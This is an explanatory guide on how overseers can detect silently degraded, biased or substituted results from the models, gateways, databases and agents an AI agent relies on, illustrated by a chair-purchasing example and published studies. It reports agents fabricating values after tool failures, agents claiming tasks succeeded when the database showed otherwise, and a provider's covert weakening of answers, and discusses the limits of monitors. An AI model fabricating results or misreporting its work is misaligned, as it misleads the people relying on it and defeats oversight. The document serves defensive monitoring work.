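# Detecting quietly degraded or biased results from the services an AI agent depends on

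## What a quietly degraded or biased result is

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in steps, calling outside services and using what they return. These services, called the agent's components, can be rented models, search engines, databases, software tools and sometimes other agents. The organisation that runs a component is its provider, and the agent's owner usually cannot see what happens on the provider's machines. A silent fault occurs when a component returns a wrong or worsened result in the usual format, without an error message or warning. Finding silent faults is partly the job of the agent and partly the job of its overseer, the person or system responsible for checking the agent and its components.

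### A purchasing agent on two days

Suppose a company asks its AI agent to buy 200 office chairs. The agent uses web search to find suppliers and a price database to look up what they charge. Another firm's agent summarises the suppliers' contracts. A model API, meaning a language model that the company rents over the internet, compares the offers and drafts the order.

On Monday the price database is down and returns error code 503, "service unavailable". This is a loud failure. The agent can wait, try again or report that it has no price, and the error appears in the company's logs.

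On Tuesday, four services give the agent flawed results without reporting any errors. The database lists a chair at $118, though it has cost $131 since last week. The search engine puts suppliers that its owner has a stake in at the top of the list. The second agent drops everything after page 25 of a 40-page contract and returns a fluent summary that omits the late-delivery clause on page 31. The model API advertises a large model but passes the comparison to a smaller, cheaper one. The order still goes out on time and looks like any other order.

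Experiments suggest that agents cope far better with tools that fail openly than with tools that return plausible but faulty data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately introduced faults into the tools of four agents over 2,100 runs and graded each final answer against the truth. When the operating system refused access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended with no answer or with an admission that the data was unavailable. When a tool returned truncated but plausible data, 38.3% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. One agent received half the rows of a revenue table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total, when the true figure was $48,750. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports such fabricated answers in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, and finds that the rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool's reply signals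 the failure.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports milder effects. Its experiments corrupted a single tool output in each of 3,175 runs, and 87.5% of the judged runs still reached the right answer, although 54.8% did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Every later tool call in those runs returned uncorrupted output, so the agent could still come across the correct facts. The purchasing agent looks up each price only once, in one database, so it has no later result that could correct a wrong price.

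### Degraded, biased and throttled

A degraded result is of lower quality than the component normally gives or has promised. The stale price, the summary with a missing clause and the smaller model's comparison are all degraded. A biased result leans systematically towards some answer, party or group, as the search ranking does. A result can have one of these properties without the other. A database whose prices are off by a few dollars at random, as often too high as too low, is degraded but unbiased. A ranking can be biased even if every supplier on it is real, relevant and correctly described.

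Throttling means giving a request less speed, context, computation or output than it should get. Timing a request can reveal slowness but not a cut in context. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied gateways, which pass requests on to models run by others. They use "silent truncation" for a gateway dropping part of the conversation or the reply because of its own hidden limits, as distinct from a model reaching its documented limit. Model substitution means answering with a different or altered model under the advertised name.

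The older literature on reliable computing uses some of these words differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, uses "silent failure" for when a component delivers nothing at all, and "unsignaled failure" for when it delivers a bad result without warning.

Degradation is a change in how often a service gives good answers, so ordinary random variation doesn't count. Language models pick their words partly by chance, and an early difference can change the course of the whole task. In Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two runs of the same model on the same task, with every tool working, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate ranged from 84.4% for the most consistent model to 41.7% for three others. If the purchasing agent picks one supplier today and another tomorrow, that alone doesn't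 indicate a fault.

An announced change is also a separate matter. If a provider gives notice that it will retire a model in March, the replacement may do this company's work worse, but the fault is not silent, and the remedy is to read the notice. Whether a result is faulty also depends on what the provider promised. If a provider promises to refresh its database of prices daily, a price that is twenty hours old is acceptable, but one that is a week old is a fault. Many providers promise nothing so exact, which leaves past behaviour as the only standard, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures "can be subjective and disputable".

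Not every deviation matters. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of silent tool errors, defines a threshold. Let *o* be the tool's output, *o\** the correct output and *d* the distance between them. A mistake calls for action only when *d*(*o*, *o\**) > ε, where ε is the deviation beyond which the result of the whole task gets worse. If a rival chair costs $125, the database's price of $118 leads to the right choice as long as the true price is below $125. So ε is $7, and the actual error of $13 exceeds it.

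### Accident, saving, policy and attack

Silent faults have four kinds of cause. *Accident* covers bugs, wrong settings and stale caches. *Resource saving* covers steps providers take to save money, time or machine capacity, such as routing requests to a cheaper model. *Deliberate policy* covers providers' decisions to weaken or tilt results for certain users or purposes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic built safeguards to make its models' answers less useful to firms that copy a model by training on its output. An honest customer whose traffic looks similar could conceivably receive weakened answers too. *Attack* covers altering results to cause harm or for gain, as when an intruder edits the price database.

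Accidental and deliberate causes can combine to degrade a service. In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes and wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". According to The Decoder, one change was a caching bug, but another was deliberate. The company lowered the default reasoning effort to cut delays, after finding only slightly worse results in its own tests. Avižienis and colleagues classify this kind of choice as a deliberate but non-malicious fault, which results from a trade-off and which people often recognise as a fault only after the damage.

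How much evidence a clean test provides depends on the cause of the fault. A hundred clean tests are good evidence against a common bug but much weaker evidence against an adversary. If the price feed froze last week, the overseer's test request gets a stale price just as the agent's request does, so enough testing will reveal the fault. But a provider that saves money by substituting models has a reason to serve tests from the real model, if it can recognise them. A test from an unflagged account will not reveal a policy that applies only to flagged accounts. An attacker may tamper only with orders above $10,000, or may give different parties different answers, which engineers call a Byzantine fault.

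### The missing answer

An agent usually cannot test a result by comparing it with the right answer, because it called the component to get that answer. The purchasing agent, for example, queries the database because it does not know today's price of the chair.

Software testers have long faced the same difficulty. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an ideal oracle as one that always gives the right verdict, and note that nobody has one except in trivial cases. They write that a human is the last resort when automatic methods are not enough. In the chair example, a buyer would have to phone the supplier, which is the work the company wanted the agent to take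 over.

Sun and colleagues found that an agent may not work out an answer itself even when it can. They gave language models simple arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number, sometimes inventing a justification, and their accuracy was up to 47% lower than with no calculator. A person multiplying 120 by 131 expects a number above 10,000 that ends in zero, and would question a result that met neither condition. An agent can't check a chair's price this way, because $118 and $131 are equally believable.

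Four substitutes can stand in for the missing answer.

*Internal checks* test whether a result is consistent with itself and with related results. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use the example of a function that identifies leap years, which must accept only years divisible by 4. Checking this takes little computation and catches gross errors, but a faulty function that accepted 1900, which was not a leap year, would pass. Other internal checks compare two requests. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) gives the example of a search engine, which should return more results for "software" than for "software testing". A search engine that favours its owner's suppliers can still pass this check.

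*Known answers* come from known-answer probes, which are requests that the overseer sends only to check the component and whose correct answers it already has. These probes show how the component is working but give no direct information about the chair.

*Comparison with other sources* checks a component against a second database, another search engine or a reference (a trusted source of correct behaviour). Its usefulness depends on how independent the sources are. If two price databases use the same feed, both will be stale when the feed is, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

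*Evidence from the provider* can range from a log entry to a cryptographic proof of which model ran. It may show whether a smaller model ran, but proof that a database ran the right query does not show that the price it returned is current.

Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what source one would cite to defend any verdict. They argue that this source limits how much the verdict can be trusted, however the check reaches it. If a second language model judges the chair's price "plausible" from memory, the only source is its training, whereas the supplier's current price list would settle whether the price is correct.

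### False alarms and power

Because even a healthy component varies, a test can flag a component that is working as promised or miss one that is at fault. The false-alarm rate is the probability of the first error. Power is the probability that the test flags a component that is at fault.

Suppose the price database answers 95% of probes correctly when healthy and 80% when faulty. Even the healthy database gets some wrong because some prices change after the overseer notes them but before the probe arrives. The overseer sends a batch of independent probes and raises an alarm if too many answers are wrong.

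| Probes | Alarm when | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 or more are wrong | 7.5% | 79% |
| 20 | 4 or more are wrong | 1.6% | 59% |
| 100 | 11 or more are wrong | 1.1% | 99% |

With 20 probes, a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Running more probes reduces both kinds of error but uses more resources. Because even small error rates add up, an overseer who runs the 20-probe test every day with the threshold at four should expect about six false alarms a year from a healthy database.

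Real checks have the same problem. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a model from its replies and tested them on the vendors' own endpoints. For four leading models, the classifiers attributed between 96% and 98% of replies to the right model. A check based on a single reply would therefore wrongly flag the genuine model 2% to 4% of the time.

By this measure, agents themselves are poor at detecting bad results. In Kraishan's experiments, they treated a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8% of trials, compared with 91.3% for explicit errors. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. If 5 results in 100 were wrong, an agent with these rates would flag about 3 of the 5 and about 25 of the 95 good ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false. The figures are approximate because a model did the labelling, and its labels matched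 a human coder's 85.9% of the time.

### What the agent can see, and what takes many runs

The agent sees its own request, the reply, the time the reply took and whatever else the task has put in front of it. It can use these to catch a contradiction, such as a contract summary that mentions a delivery penalty without an amount. This is also the only point at which anyone can stop a bad order before it goes out. Telling the agent to be careful may not be enough, though. When Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking for a brief check after every tool call, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues got better results by warning that the tool can err. With the broken calculator, GPT-3.5 went from 46% to 81% correct when reasoning step by step. Part of the difference is probably that their models had one output to judge, while Kraishan's were in the middle of a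 longer task.

Bias is usually hard to see in a single run, because a favoured supplier at the top of one list may simply be the best supplier. If it comes top in 90 searches out of 100, but independent reviews would put it there in only 40, the overseer has reason to investigate. Gradual decline and faults that reach only some users are also hard to see in a single run. In the Claude Code episode, any one user could have mistaken the faults for bad luck. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms.

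An overseer can compare results across dates, accounts and regions, and can send probes unrelated to today's order. But the overseer depends on what the agent recorded. If the company keeps only the finished orders, nobody can later establish that the database returned $118 or that the contract summary stopped at page 25.

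## Listing the dependencies and the ways each has failed

An overseer's first task is to list every component the agent's result depends on, so that none goes unchecked. The list should also record what each component's operator promised and what would break that promise, because the overseer cannot call a result faulty without knowing what the component was supposed to do.

### Following one request

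The easiest way to find the dependencies is to follow a single request outwards from the company's machines. When the purchasing agent asks a language model to compare two chairs, the request begins in the agent software, the program that writes the prompt, stores the history of the task and calls the tools. If the company buys several models through one account, the request then passes through a gateway to reach the provider. The provider may apply its own safety filters or settings before the model answers. The prices and contract terms in the request come from data sources, in this case the price database, the search engine and the other firm's agent. A fault in any of these five layers (agent software, gateway, provider, model and data source) can change what the agent orders without causing an error in the others.

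The promises are usually scattered over contracts, price pages, technical documentation and release notes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to record the full address of a model service, the model version it claims to offer, the date and the price tier before collecting any data. A company should also save a copy of the page containing each promise, because providers revise these pages, sometimes within days.

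A breach should be something a person or a program could observe. "Gives poor answers" is too vague to test, but anyone can check for a price more than 24 hours old if each price is dated. Where the operator has promised nothing, the overseer needs saved examples of the component's work from when it was satisfactory. Default settings also need an entry, because the operator can change them. If a company leaves a model's reasoning effort at the default, for example, the operator decides what that setting will be next month.

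Four recorded cases, each at a different layer, give an idea of what to look for.

### Claude Code: changes in the agent software

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints were all in the software around the model. Anthropic gives these dates and effects:

| Change | In effect | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, but less intelligent work |
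| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in final replies | 16 April to 20 April | Worse code |

The deletion of earlier reasoning came from a bug in a cost-saving measure. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit are available on later turns. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, but removes them from the cache after a period of inactivity. Resuming an old session is therefore expensive, so Anthropic decided to shorten such sessions by deleting old reasoning once. Instead, the software deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.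 If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step was lost. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

The dates help explain why six weeks of complaints were so hard to interpret. Two of the faults were active together from 26 March to 7 April. None was active from 10 April until the length limit was introduced on 16 April. A user who kept a diary would have seen the tool get worse, recover and get worse again. Someone who never left a session idle for an hour would have missed the bug altogether. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in user feedback.

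Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The length limit had also shown no sign of harm in several weeks of testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models only after engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time.

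Fortune (2026) reports that some customers meanwhile cancelled their subscriptions, an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and users felt "gaslit" by the company's replies. Anthropic later said that users' feedback and the specific, reproducible examples they posted had made it possible to find and fix the faults. A customer could have supplied such an example from saved sessions, version numbers and settings, but not from an impression alone.

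The model API was unaffected throughout. An overseer who sent test questions straight to the API in April would have received normal answers while the company's agent, running on Claude Code, did worse work. To catch this kind of fault, tests have to run through the same version of the agent software as the real work, use the same settings and, in this case, follow an hour's pause.

Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in a dialogue box and later added notices at startup, but most users stayed on the new default. These notices are of little use to an agent that runs unattended, unless someone is responsible for reading release notes and comparing them with the list of dependencies.

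### Claude Fable 5: a safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, on 9 June 2026. The launch announcement, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, described filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train another model on Claude's output. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer the filtered requests, and users would be told each time.

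The system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, described a further safeguard for requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure or the design of AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, under which the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead make the model less effective by altering the user's prompt, applying steering vectors or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Steering vectors are added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts the model by training a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

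A fault this rare is very hard to find by sampling. At a rate of 0.03%, someone drawing requests at random from all traffic would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including one affected request, and would then still have to notice that the answer was weak. The rate could be much higher for the affected organisations. If they sent no more traffic than the average customer, the safeguard would have touched at least about 30% of their requests. Developers of AI models probably send far more than average, which would lower that share, but it would still be well above 0.03%. An estimate for all customers is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular one.

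Anthropic had reasons both for the restriction and for hiding it. Anthropic writes in the revised *System Card* (2026) that it worries about speeding up other developers whose systems may be as risky as its own but less well protected. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to ignore those terms. A company spokesperson quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) also argued on national security grounds that Claude should not help adversaries improve their chips.

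In a statement that frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company gave a technical reason for hiding the safeguards. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Invisible safeguards could be narrower and ship quickly "with very few false positives". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this reasoning in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Attackers can learn from each visible refusal which wording the filter catches, so the developer has to block many more harmless requests to leave fewer gaps.

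Mowshowitz nevertheless considers the policy a serious mistake. If it affects 0.03% of requests but users worry about 3% of them, he argues, the suspicion does more harm than visibly downgrading ten times as many requests would have. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, wrote in Interconnects that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. Other critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought "secret sabotage" would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

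The critics have the better case on the narrower question of detection. Anthropic's claim of few false positives may well have been true, but nobody outside the company could test it, because a researcher who got a wrongly weakened answer could not tell that the filter was at fault rather than the model. The model was also supposed to stay helpful in every other respect, which left users little to notice. People learned of the safeguard from page 13 of the system card, and there is no sign that anyone found it by testing.

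Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days of the launch. In its apps, flagged requests now go to an Opus model and the user receives a notice. The API by default blocks flagged requests and returns a reason with a category, so an agent can handle the block like any other error. The revised system card mentions the earlier safeguard but no longer contains the original description, which is a good reason to save copies of such documents.

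Anthropic warned Goldman that, with the added visibility, users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. The filters for other subjects were already oversensitive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how its author was moved to the older model after asking "What is protein?" That error was at least visible, and the same question worked normally soon afterwards.

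Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the original safeguard switched users to a less capable model, but the original system card ruled that out. The press account could mislead an overseer, because a test designed to recognise Opus 4.8 would not have detected the safeguard.

### Shadow APIs: the wrong model, or the right one working badly

Fable 5's users dealt with the company that made the model, whereas users of the "shadow APIs" studied by Zhang and colleagues go through a reseller. These services sell access to proprietary models in places where the official provider does not offer it, and they do not document how a request reaches the model. A customer replaces the official address in a program with the reseller's and leaves the model's name unchanged. Many of the researchers who use these services work in countries such as China, where the official APIs are restricted, and others find the official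 prices too high.

To find the services, Zhang and colleagues began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. The code for 92 of them called language model APIs, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other programs that called the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They identified 17 services, used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

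The team tested three popular services between September and December 2025. Each sold the same eight models, giving 24 endpoints (one for each model on each service). They identified the models by fingerprinting, which compares a service's replies to set questions with the replies of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the resemblance was unusually weak. When the team tried the method on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the correctly labeled ones. At that rate, 24 correctly labeled endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

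Some of the mismatches look like cost-cutting. One service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two services answered requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with what appeared to be its non-reasoning one. But in four of the eleven cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, so a failed identity check does not always mean the customer got a weaker model.

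The worst results came from Gemini-2.5-flash, even though the fingerprints at all three shadow APIs matched that model. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, it answered 83.82% correctly through Google's official API and about 37% through each shadow API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the genuine model but switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money.

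For this reason they distinguish three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Behavioural divergence* means that a service's results differ measurably from the official ones. It does not identify the cause.
- *Model substitution* requires more. The team speaks of it only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then treats the match as support, not proof.
- A *deceptive model claim* means that a service sells an endpoint under one model's name while the fingerprint matches another. The term does not imply intent, and a reseller may have been misled by its own supplier.

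The MedQA result is strong evidence that the three services' answers diverge from the official API's, but it is not evidence that they substituted another model. The cause is unknown. The services agreed with the official API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions, and three operators who had each degraded their service independently would be unlikely to end up so close together. They may share a supplier, or the official API may have handled some setting in the test requests differently. A customer could correctly report a gap of 47 percentage points on the same questions, but would probably be wrong to accuse the services of swapping the model.

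Apparent evidence of substitution can also be wrong. At two services, the fingerprint of the model sold as GPT-5 was closest to that of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the model scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the advertised model on standard tests, but that is hard to believe here because another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3.33% on the same exam. The match was also loose, with a distance from the reference of 21 to 24, compared with 13 for the official GPT-5. More likely, the fingerprint test misidentified the model, or the services changed models between the two tests.

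Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest one. Some better clues are free: whether the seller documents its route to the model, whether it is a registered company, and whose account with the official provider it uses.

### Gateways: switching, truncation and billing

Gateways are a broader group than shadow APIs, and many companies use them just to avoid managing several accounts. Lin and colleagues compared ten unnamed commercial gateways with the official APIs on the content of replies, memory over a long conversation, billing and response times.

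To check the content of replies, the team wrote 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography. Each model had to return its reasoning steps and answer in a fixed format, so that the team could compare features that vary less from run to run than the wording does, such as the number of steps, the length of the reply and whether the answer was right. The team collected 15,840 replies from 24 models through the official APIs to train and test their classifiers, then counted how many of a gateway's replies the classifiers attributed to the advertised model.

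The memory test is a conversation of 25 turns. It begins by telling the model that it is a toy expert whose favourite toy is LEGO, then moves on to plastics. At turn 10 the user asks for the model's profession, and at turn 11 the user changes the favourite toy to Transformers. After a dozen turns about electric cars and other topics, the last two turns ask for the profession and the favourite toy. If a gateway quietly drops the early part of the conversation, the model should fail. The team ran the conversation five times per model, which gives 15 checks.

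Results for the official API and four of the gateways show how little the faults had to do with one another:

| Service | Replies recognised as GPT-4o | Replies recognised as GPT-5 | Memory checks passed, GPT-4o | Overcharge, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | 98% | 97% | 15 of 15 | 0% |
| o\*er | 93% | 97% | 15 of 15 | 0% |
| o\*ey | 90% | 92% | 11 of 15 | 62.8% |
| a\*yi | 62% | 48% | 6 of 15 | 0% |
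| b\*ie | 47% | 13% | 13 of 15 | 0% |

The gateway b\*ie had the lowest recognition rates but billed correctly and did fairly well on memory. The gateway o\*ey did well on recognition but charged 62.8% more than its published prices implied. A customer who checked only one of these could easily have approved a gateway that failed badly on another.

The figures do not establish that b\*ie sent 87% of GPT-5 requests to another model. The classifier might also have failed to recognise GPT-5 if the gateway had used the real model but rewritten the prompts or cut the replies short. A low recognition rate is what Zhang and colleagues call divergence. Lin and colleagues report that at several gateways the classifiers often attributed GPT-5 replies to models outside the GPT-5 family. This makes switching more plausible, and they present it as a possibility.

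Truncation is even harder to establish. The gateway a\*yi failed most of the memory checks for GPT-4o, but Lin and colleagues note that the cause could be either a weaker model or a shortened conversation. Models can also fail these checks without a gateway. GPT-4o-mini passed only 8 of its 15 checks through the official API, but 13 through o\*ey. A result better than the official one also suggests that the customer is not getting what the label describes.

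Billing was mostly in order. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged exactly what their published prices and reported usage implied. One of the eight, z\*ng, charged more than four times as much as the official API, but it had published those prices. A gateway that overstated the number of tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text) would still pass this check if it charged its published price for each one, so the method also includes a token count on the customer's side.

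All these measurements come from one location and one period, and a gateway can change its routing at any time. Lin and colleagues found nothing in the gateways' public documents disclosing the practices they tested for. If a gateway has never promised to forward whole conversations, a company listing its dependencies should ask for that promise before relying on the gateway.

### The purchasing agent's fault list

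The company buying 200 chairs can now fill in its own list. Suppose it reaches the model through a gateway and has found or asked for the following promises.

| Layer | Promise | Breach | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Keeps the full history of an order; reasoning effort stays at "high" | Drops earlier steps; changes the effort setting | Software version, settings and full history of each order |
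| Gateway | Forwards requests and replies unchanged to the named model, at published prices | Shortens the text, uses another model or overcharges | Text sent and received, own token count, invoices |
| Provider | Gives notice whenever a safeguard blocks or reroutes a request | Weakens an answer without notice | Notices, error categories, saved copies of the documentation |
| Model | Is the exact version named in the order | Is another model or an altered version | Model name in each reply, regular test results |
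| Data source: price database | Updates every price daily | Returns a price more than 24 hours old | Price, date of last update, time of the query |
| Data source: search engine | Ranks by relevance; promises nothing about suppliers its owner has a stake in | Ranks those suppliers above equally good ones | Full rankings, ownership of the suppliers |
| Data source: contract-summary agent | Covers every page of contracts up to 100 pages | Leaves out pages without a warning | Original contract, summary, pages covered |

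The search engine's entry is the weakest, because the ranking doesn't clearly break any promise its owner has made. The company has had to set its own standard, and its only remedy may be to change search engines. The contract-summary agent has its own model, software and perhaps a gateway, none of which the company can see, so the company should ask the other firm for a list like this one.

Filling in the last column can expose gaps before any test has run. If Tuesday's reply from the price database contained only "$118", neither the agent nor the overseer could have told from it that the price was out of date. To detect this, the company would have to ask the database's provider to include the date of the last update, or get current prices for a few chairs from another source.

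## Checking a single result as it arrives

A program can test most replies before the agent acts on them, though a price with no date attached gives it almost nothing to check. The easiest tests to run need only the reply itself. Others need stored results, access to another system or a second request.

### Format and plausible range

A format check compares a reply with the component's schema, which lists the fields a reply should have and the type of each. It takes very little computation and catches obvious faults, such as a web server's error page where a price list should be. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes an agent that took a cached error page for real content and wrote a confident analysis based on it. But all four of Tuesday's faulty results would pass, because the price is a number, the list of suppliers is a list, and the contract summary and the model's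 comparison are ordinary text.

A range check tests whether the values make sense. A price must be positive, a delivery date can't come before the order date, and the lines of an invoice must add up to the total. Writing such rules by hand for every tool is tedious, so Panthi and Abdelfattah wrote a program that infers them from records of normal runs. If a numeric field appears in at least three records and is always above zero, the program requires it to be above zero in future results. If two fields fit one straight line in at least four records, as a price with and without sales tax would, it requires future results to fit the same line. It drops a rule if even one of the normal records breaks it. The program processed 400 normal runs in under two seconds without calling a model.

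The two researchers then injected faults into tasks other than those the rules came from. The checker flagged 79.6% of the silent faults and 1.39% of the sound results. If 5 results in 100 were faulty, about three-quarters of its flags would be right, compared with about one in ten for the unaided agents in Kraishan's experiments. Passing the flags to the agents raised the share of tasks they completed from 10.9% to 28.1%, but in a follow-up experiment there was no gain when the warning left out a list of other tools to try.

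The rules did much worse on faults they were not suited to express. In a second test, an author who had not seen the rules wrote faults based on real production incidents, and the checker flagged about 46% of them. It caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a similar gap in a working personal assistant with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the automated checks passed during most incidents.

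A tighter range would do harm in the case of the stale chair price. If a rule allows prices to change by up to 10% between lookups, it accepts the old price of $118, which hasn't changed, and flags the correct price of $131, which is 11% higher.

### Date and source

If the price database includes a date with each price, a program can reject the $118 immediately. The overseer should first find out what the date refers to, because some systems record when they copied a price from elsewhere, which may be long after anyone confirmed it.

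A source check tests whether the result came from the component that was supposed to produce it. If a service openly switches to another model, the model name in its API reply shows the change, but a dishonest gateway can put any name there. Logs are more reliable evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of a multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Searching each log for the final answer would have exposed the fault.

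Agents often ignore such signs even when a reply contains them. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* gave a model tool replies without a usable value and measured how often it asserted a value anyway or gave a false excuse for not answering. The rate was 45.3% when the tool replaced the value with the word "redacted", 23.3% when the value was garbled, 18.6% when it was stale, and 3.5% when the reply broke off before reaching it. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error. Truncation did far more damage in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, probably because their shortened tables still looked complete.

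Adding an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering cut the model's overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. A simple program can read that line and hold back the answer when the model writes "FAILED". But the instruction only helps with failures the model can recognise, and a careful model would still write "OK" for a result of "$118" with no date.

### Agreement with earlier results

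The agent may already have evidence against a new result. If a supplier's email from Friday quotes $131 for a chair and the database returns $118, the price is worth checking. If a summary of a 40-page contract cites nothing after page 25, something is probably missing. These comparisons take more work than a range check, because a program has to store earlier results and recognise when two concern the same chair or contract.

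Failed runs often seem to contain evidence that contradicts the error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs in detail and found such evidence, recorded before the failure, in 72% of them. No agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all 95 runs, but none of the responses removed the error. These figures call for caution because a language model annotated the runs, with high confidence in only 38 of them, and because most of the errors were the agents' own bad decisions or inventions, not faults in outside components. Even so, the figures are some reason to have a separate program or a second model check for contradictions, instead of trusting the working agent to notice them.

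Agreement between two results is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the purchasing agent looked up the chair on Monday and got $118, Tuesday's $118 matches because both prices came from the same frozen feed.

### The state of the world after an action

Some results report an action instead of a fact. Suppose the purchasing agent passes its order to the supplier's sales agent, which replies that it has reserved 200 chairs at $118. The reply is well formed, the numbers are plausible and nothing contradicts it. To find out whether the reservation exists, the company has to check the supplier's order system, which takes another call and permission to read it. The record might also show the current price of $131, though by then the company may have committed to the purchase.

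This check matters most when the component is itself an agent, because agents quite often report work they have not done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. The benchmark graded each run by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, so the agent's own account did not affect the grade. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. That is about one false report for every 13 tasks completed.

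Agents reported 45% of their failures as successes in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. In the telecom simulation, the customer could also operate the system and see whether a change had worked. This may have reduced false reports, but Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the telecom data contain only 15 such reports and the three kinds of task differ in other ways. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

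A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the record and judge whether the task is complete. Advani tested five such judges and measured how often each rated a random false report as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges relied too heavily on confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false reports and the best judge caught 13%.

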